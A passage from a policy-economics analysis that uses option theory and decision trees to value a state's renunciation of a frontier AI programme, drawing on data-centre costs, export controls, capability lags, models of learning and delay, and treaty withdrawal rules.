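China published almost nothing useful about costs, so analysts worked mainly from aerial photographs. A reactor at Pao-t'ou looked like a French one that had cost about $16 million, so they estimated that the Chinese reactor had cost $15–20 million. From such comparisons, they estimated that China had spent about $1 billion in all by the end of 1964. Alan Smith considered this the least precise of the estimates.

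For the Soviet Union, analysts combined local prices for inputs such as construction and electricity with American contractors' estimates of equipment costs. To convert dollars into roubles, they compared prices for well over 100 goods and activities. The right rate ranged from 2 roubles per dollar for some equipment to 15 for electricity.

American costs could also be a poor guide to foreign ones. The French uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte was going to cost 25 to 50 per cent more than early American facilities of roughly the same size, after adjusting for inflation.

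Forecasts were less reliable than accounts of past spending. In early 1963 analysts projected how much France would authorise for its whole nuclear programme. Their figures for the first two years fell between what France authorised and what it spent, but their figure for 1966 was 9.3 billion francs, and by 1965 it looked as if France would spend only 6 to 7 billion. The intelligence community nevertheless forecast, with about 95 per cent confidence, that French military nuclear spending for 1965 to 1970 would be $6 billion, plus or minus $1 billion.

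Even an accurate total is a poor guide to what a programme can do. West Germany had spent $850 million by the end of 1964 but had no weapons programme. Alan Smith estimates that France spent $1.1 billion, not much more, before its first nuclear test. India had spent about a quarter as much as West Germany and had all the facilities needed to make the material for a small number of weapons.

### What the stages of an AI programme cost

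The methods for AI are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, finds data centres through company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media, according to its *Methodology*. It also uses satellite images and building permits.

A typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spreading the initial cost over the life of the equipment brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The figures are for a model facility with Nvidia GB200 systems and grid power.

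Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows, using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, that the cost of the largest training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling every year, and is now in the hundreds of millions of dollars. An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 leading models found growth of 2.4 times a year.

The final run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare it with everything three companies spent on computing for research and development:

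| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. This is a problem for the three-stage AI tree, where research cost only 2 of the total 52. With the other figures unchanged, the state shouldn't start if research costs more than 7.8. A follower might avoid some of this expense by copying what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

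These are private costs, and the totals for whole companies are much larger. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Both figures include the cost of serving customers, which a national programme might do on a much smaller scale. Staff costs are harder to find, and Epoch AI couldn't separate them from Anthropic's other expenses.

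Industry-wide AI spending is larger still, and a government that used it to estimate the cost of one programme would greatly overstate that cost. The biggest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half.

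National budgets are much smaller. India's cabinet approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. Canada's 2024 budget set aside about C$2 billion for AI computing, and South Korea's government proposed about 10 trillion won, or $7 billion, for AI in its 2026 budget. These plans may have grown since, and the Indian and Korean ones also fund much besides frontier models. Even the South Korean sum would cover less than a fifth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. In the United States and China, companies build the leading models, so a government budget wouldn't show what those models cost.

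Converting costs between countries is as difficult as it was for the CIA. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares the hardware costs of an American data centre, at just over $5.6 billion, and a Chinese one, at nearly $4.2 billion. The Chinese hardware costs 25 per cent less but includes many fewer units.

The cost of a data centre can therefore be measured, at least for an American facility. Experts can estimate the cost of the research that leads up to a successful model, using the company figures as a starting point.

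### Build time and the chip rule of November 2026

Construction times can also be measured. Finke's figure for the fastest frontier data centre, for example, is four months. But a company that builds this quickly already has engineers, suppliers and a power connection. Experts would have to judge how much longer a state without these would need.

Another state can also change the answer. On 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip controls by renting American chips in other countries. BIS (2026) presented the rule as aligning controls on remote access with those on shipping chips.

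*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption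 for many American-owned users.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai was already behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because American developers had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. One source said the rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. These forecasts date from a week after the rule took effect, and the companies could still find other suppliers.

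A delay of this kind can remove most of an option's value. With two years between stages and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the AI tree gave a price of 2.6 for renouncing before the research. Doubling the interval to four years cuts the price to 0.6, with the chances of success and the costs unchanged. This calculation excludes any ground lost to rivals in the extra years.

The rule may also have made programmes elsewhere cheaper. The cost of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, as Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. But a few weeks of data can't show that the rule caused the fall.

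American policy had moved the other way earlier in the year. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 BIS began reviewing exports of some advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Forecasting what a Chinese programme will cost therefore partly means forecasting American policy.

If the United States has to compensate China for renouncing a programme, it can reduce the amount by tightening export controls before the talks. China would presumably want compensation based on the programme's value before the controls. Option theory can be used to calculate the value before and after the controls, but not to decide which value should set the compensation.

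### What counts as technical success

A programme's chance of success depends heavily on how closely the state needs to match the best model. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. China has therefore succeeded throughout that period if success means staying within 14 months of the best model, but no country outside the United States has succeeded if it means matching that model.

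The answer may also vary with the intended use. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testing bodies tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that required exploiting a software flaw. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. A state that wants an AI programme for its economy might count Kimi K3 as a success, while one that wants it for offensive cyber operations might not.

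Experts can estimate the chance of success if they first agree on a target. But their evidence comes mostly from companies that survived long enough to release a good model. Failed programmes leave fewer records, so estimates based on the survivors will tend to be too high.

### The value of success and the loss from waiting

Revenue is the easiest part of a programme's value to observe. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, although Chinese models are only months behind. A developer that is slightly behind may therefore lose most of the market. Lower prices or weaker sales abroad could also explain the revenue gap.

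For a state, the main benefit may be security, which revenue figures don't measure. Tests like those on Kimi K3 can measure a model's abilities, but not what those abilities would be worth to a government in a crisis that may never happen.

The value could also be negative. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports a worked example in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI at 75 per cent if development goes ahead at full speed. A government that believed this would pay to give up its option, provided that other countries stopped too, while one that thought the danger negligible might demand a very large sum for the same option. No past programme can show which government is right, and by the time the outcome was known it would be too late to act on it. Experts can make a reasonable attempt at estimating the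 commercial part of the option's value, but there is no defensible estimate of its total value to the state.

In cash terms, the yearly loss from waiting is the revenue forgone minus the running costs avoided, and for some developers it has been negative. Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was an operating loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about half of what it spent on R&D computing in the year to June. A state with similar finances would have saved money by waiting, although companies accept such losses because they expect to earn more later.

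The security a state forgoes while it waits is as hard to value as the security it would gain by building, yet the option's value is very sensitive to what the state loses by waiting.

### Why volatility is the weakest input

Analysts usually estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, which a national AI programme doesn't have. Even if auditors valued a programme every year for ten years, the estimate would be rough. With n observations, the standard error of a volatility σ is about σ/√(2n), so an estimate of 40 per cent after ten years would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Within one standard error of that estimate, the price of the right to build a programme that costs 100 and is worth 100 today ranges from 37 to 52. If an analyst can say only that volatility is between 20 and 80 per cent, the price could be anywhere from 25 to 69.

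An AI company's share price, the obvious substitute, reflects the profits investors expect rather than the benefit to the country. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The July value was about 600 times the company's 2025 revenue, which shows that investors expected large profits. It isn't evidence that the benefit to China of having a national AI industry rose ninefold in six months.

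Profits and national advantage can move in opposite directions. If a government took over a company's best model for military use and banned its sale, the company's share price would probably collapse just as the programme became most useful to the state. A company that gave up frontier research to sell cheap chatbots might see its shares rise.

An analyst could instead ask experts for a range. If they were 80 per cent sure that a programme worth 100 today would be worth between 60 and 170 in a year, the implied volatility would be about 40 per cent. Unlike estimates of most inputs, this one could not be checked against later events, because nobody will observe the programme's value next year either. Volatility therefore has no defensible estimate. This is a serious weakness in the pricing formula but not in a decision tree, which doesn't use volatility.

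### The discount rate

The discount rate is easier to estimate. In its data-centre model, Epoch AI uses the average return that lenders and shareholders require from companies in computer services. That suits a private developer but not a state, which can usually borrow for less. A decision tree can use the riskless rate, which analysts can measure from daily government bond yields. Any addition for risks that the state can't spread among its citizens is a matter of judgement.

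### How fast an idle programme falls behind

Several organisations measure how far one group of developers trails another. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. It judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, but as capable in cyber tasks as one from February 2026. According to Epoch AI, models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, but its *Data Insights* puts the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months.

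The gap looks very small on other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, but a small difference in scores can represent months of work.

Part of the disagreement comes from how analysts define a lag. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's model rarely matches a leader's exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that an analyst can compare the follower's model with the leader's model just above or below it, or fit a trend line to each group. The choice can change the result by months. The four-month lag for downloadable models corresponds to a gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index. But Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain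 would take nearly seven months.

All these figures describe developers that kept working. A programme that stopped work for a year would fall 14 points behind, nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It would also fall behind in equipment, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. After a two-year halt, the rest of the world would be buying about six times as much computing power per quarter as when the programme stopped.

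Catching up may be easier than those numbers suggest, because a late starter can use better chips and copy methods that others have tested. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computing power to follow the original path, compared with half if it had started on time. But this result depends on the developer's stock of chips quadrupling during that year. A state barred by treaty from buying chips would not have that advantage.

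The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On that estimate, a leading state that paused alone for a year would lose its whole lead. Experts can estimate how fast an idle programme would fall behind, using data on active developers as a starting point. They have much less evidence about the loss of staff and unwritten know-how, which may determine whether a state could restart at all.

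### The inputs compared

| Input | Best evidence in late 2026 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each stage | $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre; final training runs take 10–23% of R&D computing at three companies | Measurable for data centres; expert judgement for research and staff |
| Time to build | About four months for the fastest frontier data centre; Moonshot fears its release interval will double | Measurable for existing developers; expert judgement for a new programme or after a change in export rules |
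| Chance of technical success | No frontier model from outside the United States since 2023; Chinese models 4–14 months behind | Expert judgement, once the target is clear |
| Value if successful | Chinese firms earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic | Expert judgement for revenue; no defensible estimate for security or catastrophic risk |
| Volatility | Share prices, such as Z.ai's ninefold rise in six months | No defensible estimate |
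| Yearly loss from waiting | Developers' revenues and losses | Expert judgement for income; no defensible estimate for security |
| Discount rate | Government bond yields | Measurable if the tree accounts for risk separately |
| Speed at which an idle programme falls behind | Frontier rises 14 index points a year; a rival would need about a year to overtake a halted leader's position | Expert judgement, weakest for lost staff and know-how |

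## Whether renouncing or building is the irreversible step

Option theory favours whichever step a state can undo, so it matters whether the state could restart an idle programme. The state should keep its programme if only renouncing is irreversible, and wait if only building is.

### Why renunciation may be final

A state that hopes to lead in a frontier technology can't give up its programme and buy its position back later. The programme depends on people who have learned to work together on problems few others have faced. When the funding ends, they move to other countries or other fields, taking a lot of knowledge they never wrote down. Chip suppliers find other customers. Rivals outside the treaty keep advancing and may end the state's opportunity to lead altogether.

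A state content to follow loses less by renouncing, because it could start again from published methods and from models that anyone can download. A state that renounces is therefore more likely to lose its position relative to competitors than its ability to build such models at all.

### Why building may be final

A state that regrets an AI programme loses the money it spent, as a firm does when it regrets a factory, but the state may also find that cancelling the programme doesn't undo the harm.

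Building AI can be hard to reverse. Engineers take their knowledge to new employers, spies steal model files, and nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. Users also come to depend on the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. The worst harm would be a permanent loss of human control over AI.

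### Build, learn first or renounce

Suppose a state can build now and gain 10 with a chance of 0.9, or lose 50 with a chance of 0.1. Building now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4,

so the NPV rule favours building. The state could instead spend a few years finding out whether the programme is dangerous, and build only if it is safe. The delay reduces the gain from a safe programme to 8, but the state avoids the loss:

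0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2.

In this example, the state should pause rather than renounce the programme permanently, even though the possible loss is five times the possible gain. Pausing raises the expected result from 4 to 7.2, so the state needs no compensation for it. Permanent renunciation would yield 0.

This result assumes that the harm is final and the pause isn't. More generally, let L be the loss if the programme proves dangerous and k the chance that the state can still restart after a pause. Pausing is better than building now if

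7.2 × k > 9 − 0.1 × L.

When L, the loss from a dangerous programme, is 50, pausing is better than building now only if k, the chance of being able to restart, is above 0.56. A state that thinks it has only an even chance of reassembling its programme therefore does better to build now. If it could shut down a dangerous programme after losing only 18, building now would be worth 7.2, the same as pausing with a certain restart. If the loss would be 90, building now is worth nothing, and any chance of restarting is enough to justify a pause. Since both steps may be partly irreversible, the state has to estimate k and L rather than decide which step is irreversible.

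### Quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value

Economists have two measures of what a state gains by waiting. One is quasi-option value, which Arrow, Fisher and Henry developed and Hanemann extended in 1989. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) defines it as the value of postponing when the decision-maker expects to learn, minus the value of postponing when they don't.

In the example, postponing with learning is worth 7.2. Without learning, the state would later face the same danger for a smaller prize. If the possible loss is still 50, building then is worth

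0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 50 = 2.2.

The quasi-option value is 7.2 − 2.2 = 5, which is the expected harm that learning allows the state to avoid.

The Dixit–Pindyck value is the extra worth of being able to wait rather than having to choose now between building and never building. The best plan is worth 7.2 if the state can wait and 4 if it can't, so this value is 3.2.

Fisher had argued that the two values were the same quantity. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), in 2005 Mensink and Requate found a faulty step in that argument, and Fisher conceded that the values are equal only in special cases. The 150-or-50 programme is one such case, where both values are 25 because neither building at once nor waiting without learning is worth anything.

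The least the state should accept for permanent renunciation is 7.2, which is the NPV of building now (4) plus the Dixit–Pindyck value (3.2). An official who added the quasi-option value of 5 to the NPV would get 9 and overpay by 1.8. Traeger instead adds the quasi-option value to the 2.2 the state would gain from postponing without learning, which also gives 7.2. The state should wait because 7.2 is greater than the NPV of building now.

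The finance paper describes the same difference in terms of traded options. The Dixit–Pindyck value is an option's time value, the amount by which its price exceeds the gain from using it immediately. The quasi-option value is the value of whichever is worth less, a call or a put. Here the call is the right to build later, worth 7.2, and the put is the right to escape a commitment to build later, worth 5, so the quasi-option value is 5. If the widget factory instead costs 1,600 and widgets sell for 200 today and either 100 or 300 from next year, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 173 and the quasi-option value is 227.

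*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* concludes that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. The concept could still help a government that has already signed a pause. Before signing, the government should pay at most 3.2 for research that would reveal the danger, because it could instead build now and get 4. After signing, it can't build during the pause, so the same research is worth 5 to it.

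### If waiting teaches nothing, or harm is likelier

If the state in the example would learn nothing by waiting, it should build now, which is worth 4, rather than wait, which is worth 2.2. If it would learn only part of what it needs to know, because its research would detect a dangerous programme with probability q and never raise a false alarm, pausing is worth 2.2 + 5q. This is more than 4 only if q is above 0.36, so a pause can be worthwhile even if the research would miss more than half of all dangerous programmes.

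The next table changes the chance of harm and keeps the gains and losses the same.

| Chance of harm | Build now | Wait, learn, build if safe | Wait, learn nothing, build anyway | Best choice if waiting teaches | Best choice if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.8 | 7.8 | 6.8 | Build now | Build now |
| 10% | 4 | 7.2 | 2.2 | Pause | Build now |
| 30% | −8 | 5.6 | −9.4 | Pause | Never build |
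| 60% | −26 | 3.2 | −26.8 | Pause | Never build |

If the state can learn by waiting, pausing is best once the chance of harm exceeds about 4 per cent. If it can't, it should build when the chance is below one in six and never build when it is higher. The state therefore gives something up by renouncing permanently unless the chance of harm is above one in six and it would learn nothing by waiting.

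Even then, a permanent promise has no advantage over a conditional one in this example. Suppose the chance of harm is 30 per cent and the state promises not to build unless research shows that the programme is safe. The condition is worth 5.6 if the research succeeds, and the state loses nothing by including it if the research fails.

### Learning by waiting or by building

Several recent economic models address how fast a society should develop or adopt AI, but none estimates the value of one state's renunciation. They differ in their assumptions about how people learn whether the technology is dangerous, and in the example these assumptions can determine whether pausing or building is the better choice.

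Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. In their numerical illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it at that point can't switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times what the sector produces. The chance of a disaster falls slowly with each year that passes without one, reaching about 8 per cent after 20 years.

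The best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where it could do the least damage. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 per cent and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 per cent. A better technology should be adopted more slowly because the potential damage grows with its abilities, and because a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with output, a better technology should be adopted faster.

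These timescales depend on parameters that Acemoglu and Lensman describe as hugely uncertain, and on the assumption that society learns at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. That assumption may be reasonable for a country that holds back while others go ahead, because it can watch what happens to them. A treaty that stopped everyone would remove that source of evidence, and the signatories would have to learn from research instead.

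The case for delay weakens if people learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and regulators can react. But reacting helps only if the harm isn't final, as when regulators withdraw a tutoring program that has harmed pupils. They couldn't correct a permanent loss of control over AI after seeing it happen.

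A state can sometimes learn from a trial small enough to limit the damage. Suppose that waiting teaches nothing, but a trial at a tenth of full scale would reveal whether the programme is dangerous. If the trial does only a tenth of the harm and a safe programme still yields 8 afterwards, this plan is worth

0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.7,

which is better than building at full scale now. If even the trial could do the full harm of 50, the plan is worth only 2.2. A treaty that bans small experiments along with large ones would therefore be costly if the danger grows with scale, but not if a small system could be as dangerous as a large one.

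Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models learning both by waiting and by building. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and it can never reverse that expansion. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing than the regulator to take risks, either because it bears too little of the harm or because it captures too much of the gain.

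They find that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as the regulator learns. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the firm to go any faster. The firm may still go slower. If a firm with a taste for risk does, its reasons for caution will also be good reasons for society.

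When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only one of the rules with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to replace later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considered learning only from development and recommended a fixed tax on research and development up to a hard quota.

The speed limit could be zero for a time, which would be a pause. It would stay at zero forever only if nothing the regulator learned could make further development worthwhile. The model therefore supports a ban that responds to evidence, but it does not cover how several governments would agree on what the evidence showed.

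Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught researchers a great deal. The second reason is stronger, because the absence of harm is weak evidence that going ahead was right. In the example above, a state that built immediately would escape harm nine times out of ten, even though building immediately was the wrong choice.

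### Deaths during the delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay also causes an irreversible loss, because people die waiting for a technology that might have saved them. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years gives a life expectancy of about 40 years.

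The risk people should accept is much lower if they can wait for safety to improve. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would lose as much expected life to ordinary causes of death as the extra safety work would save. Using Bostrom's life expectancies and constant death rates, with a 50 per cent risk at the start, the best delay is about nine years if the risk falls by a tenth each year. If it falls by 90 per cent each year, the best delay is under two years, because the work is soon done. If it falls by only 1 per cent each year, it is best not to wait at all, because too many people would die for too little extra safety. Bostrom finds that most of the best delays are under ten years. But if the initial risk is extreme and safety hardly improves, never launching is best under the model, which is the result closest to renunciation.

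These results count only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that counting them could justify very long delays if those delays made extinction less likely. In a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that a full judgement would have to include other important factors. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

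Most of the benefit in this model also doesn't depend on which country builds the superintelligence. The citizens of a state that gives up its programme lose the extra years of life only if its absence delays everyone else or they can't get the resulting medicine. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent worldwide ban than against one country's renunciation.

### A year of safety research before development

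The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, adds the possibility that safety research is less productive than people hope. Under one policy, a leading AI lab stops development for 12 months and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late, while still using all its spare computing power for safety. In the numerical scenario, the risk of catastrophe under this policy is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two.

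The 8 per cent risk applies when safety research is about 30 per cent less productive than the scenario assumes, the lowest productivity at which the policy stays within its limits on monthly risk and delay. At the assumed productivity, the risk is 2 per cent. A lab confident of that productivity could give up less in services by doing seven and a half months of safety research before development. The risk would then be 8 per cent and the loss 4.1 per cent of five-year services.

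All these figures rest on assumed judgements, most importantly those of the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 75 per cent risk, the 18 months that development takes at full speed, and the effect of a safety regime from which Gan derived the productivity of safety research. Gan states that the figures are not estimates. Others put the risk much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The share of five-year services lost under the policy also depends on timing, and would be 43 per cent if development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18.

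In the model, waiting can lower the risk even if it teaches nothing. When safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the very start lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. The early AI models are relatively safe, and the lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later spends less time at the dangerous stages. This benefit disappears if the pause begins after about the thirteenth month. A rule that cuts development from 50 to 7.7 per cent of computing power instead raises the risk by about 5 points, because dangerous AI models are in use for longer.

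### When another state builds anyway

Gan represents the rival only by a fixed limit on how long the leading lab can delay, and the other models have no rival state. For a government considering renunciation, what other states do can change which step is irreversible. In the original example, suppose that a rival will build regardless, and that if the technology is dangerous, the rival's programme alone will cause the full loss of 50 to everyone. The state then faces an expected loss of 5 whatever it does. If its own programme would add no further harm, building now brings an extra

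0.9 × 10 = 9,

while learning first brings 7.2. The state should build now, and renouncing alone would cost it 9 without preventing any harm.

If the rival would pause too, learning first is again the better choice. The irreversibility of the harm is therefore a strong argument for a joint pause, but a much weaker one for one state pausing alone.

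## How much of the option a treaty withdrawal clause preserves

A state that has joined a pause may want to resume its programme if a rival outside the treaty starts building. If the treaty allows withdrawal, the state may keep part of its option after signing, but how much of the programme's value it retains depends on more than the legal right to leave.

### The right to leave

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the default rules. A state may leave a treaty as its text provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the text doesn't mention leaving, a state may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

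A state that has renounced a weapon could find it hard to rely on the nature of the treaty to justify withdrawing. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012) describes an early draft of the rule, by Humphrey Waldock, that listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. The negotiators dropped the list, and lawyers still disagree about which treaties belong on it.

Two other provisions of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* might free a state from its obligations. A party may suspend its own obligations if another party's serious breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret weapons programme might. A state may also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties didn't foresee. Fast progress in AI probably wouldn't qualify, because governments negotiating a treaty about AI would have foreseen it.

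Negotiators can avoid these arguments by including an exit clause. The most common notice periods are twelve and six months, and a state must keep to the treaty until the notice expires. Helfer reports that 60 per cent of the treaties in a random sample of 142 had an exit clause, but more than half of the security treaties had none. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos and a co-author drew the sample.

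Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The notice must describe the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised the state's supreme interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar test. As Helfer explains, arms control treaties generally require the withdrawing state to give reasons but let it judge for itself whether they meet such a test.

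### How often states leave

In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty about once every ten days. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 (3.5 per cent) had lost any members, although the share was 14 per cent among treaties concluded in the first five years after the war.

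These numbers don't show how likely a state would be to leave an AI treaty, because they include withdrawals by states that were dropping obsolete commitments or replacing an old treaty with a new one, and they leave out threats to withdraw that won concessions. The right to leave can still be valuable if states rarely use it, just as house insurance is valuable to people who never have a fire.

States sometimes leave treaties even when they have no clear right to. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no exit clause. Helfer found that states which left international organisations in this way usually came back within a few years, and that everyone then agreed to treat the departure as a temporary absence. Resuming a technology programme is harder than resuming a seat in an organisation, which a state could do without much loss.

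### The programme that is left

A simple model separates the legal delay from the practical one. Let n be the notice period in years, L the time needed to rebuild the programme after the notice expires, and λ the yearly rate at which the programme loses value while it is idle. The retained share is then

s = exp(−λ(n + L)).

If λ is 0.5, an idle programme loses 39 per cent of its value in the first year and 39 per cent of the remainder in the second. With three months' notice, a state that can rebuild in six months retains

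exp(−0.5 × 0.75) = 69 per cent,

while one that needs two years retains 32 per cent. Other values give:

| Notice | Time to rebuild | Retained share, λ = 0.1 | Retained share, λ = 0.5 | Retained share, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 93% | 69% | 47% |
| 3 months | 2 years | 80% | 32% | 11% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 86% | 47% | 22% |
| 12 months | 2 years | 74% | 22% | 5% |

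No measurement supports any particular λ for AI, and it would be much higher if a leading developer stayed outside the treaty.

The time needed to rebuild the programme also increases after a state stops it. A state that stopped last month still has its engineers, but after ten years it may have to train new ones. The right to withdraw is therefore worth most just after signing, although that is when the state is least likely to have a new reason to use it.

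Drafters have more influence over L than over λ. They lengthen L by requiring members to dismantle data centres, and shorten it by allowing a small research group to continue, such as the committee on nuclear weapons that Switzerland kept until 1988. Finke's proposal, which has a four-month notice period, caps programmes without closing them. If a member could return to full speed six months after leaving, it would retain 66 per cent of the option at a λ of 0.5. At the same λ, a member leaving the MIRI treaty would retain 5 per cent if it had lost its capacity during the twelve months' notice and needed five years to rebuild.

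### A large share of the value, a small share of the option

The share of the *option* that survives is smaller than these percentages, because a state that resumes still has to pay for the programme. In the 150-or-50 example, a state that retains 69 per cent of the value would have a programme worth 103 in the good case and gain only 3 after paying 100 to build it. Its option is then worth about 1.5 instead of 25, so it loses 23.5 by signing. A state that retains 32 per cent would never resume, so it loses the full 25, as if the treaty had no exit clause.

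The loss is less abrupt in McDonald and Siegel's model, because the programme's value may eventually rise enough to make resuming worthwhile. With a volatility of 20 per cent, the option on the zero-NPV programme is proportional to the square of the programme's value. A state that retains 69 per cent of the programme's value therefore keeps 47 per cent of the option, or about 12 of the original 25, while a state that retains 32 per cent keeps less than 3 of the 25.

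Both calculations assume that resuming costs as much as building from nothing. A state that kept its data centres through the pause would pay less to resume and keep more of its option. Governments negotiating over compensation should therefore look at what the treaty requires members to dismantle before they argue about the notice period.

### North Korea, missile defence and landmines

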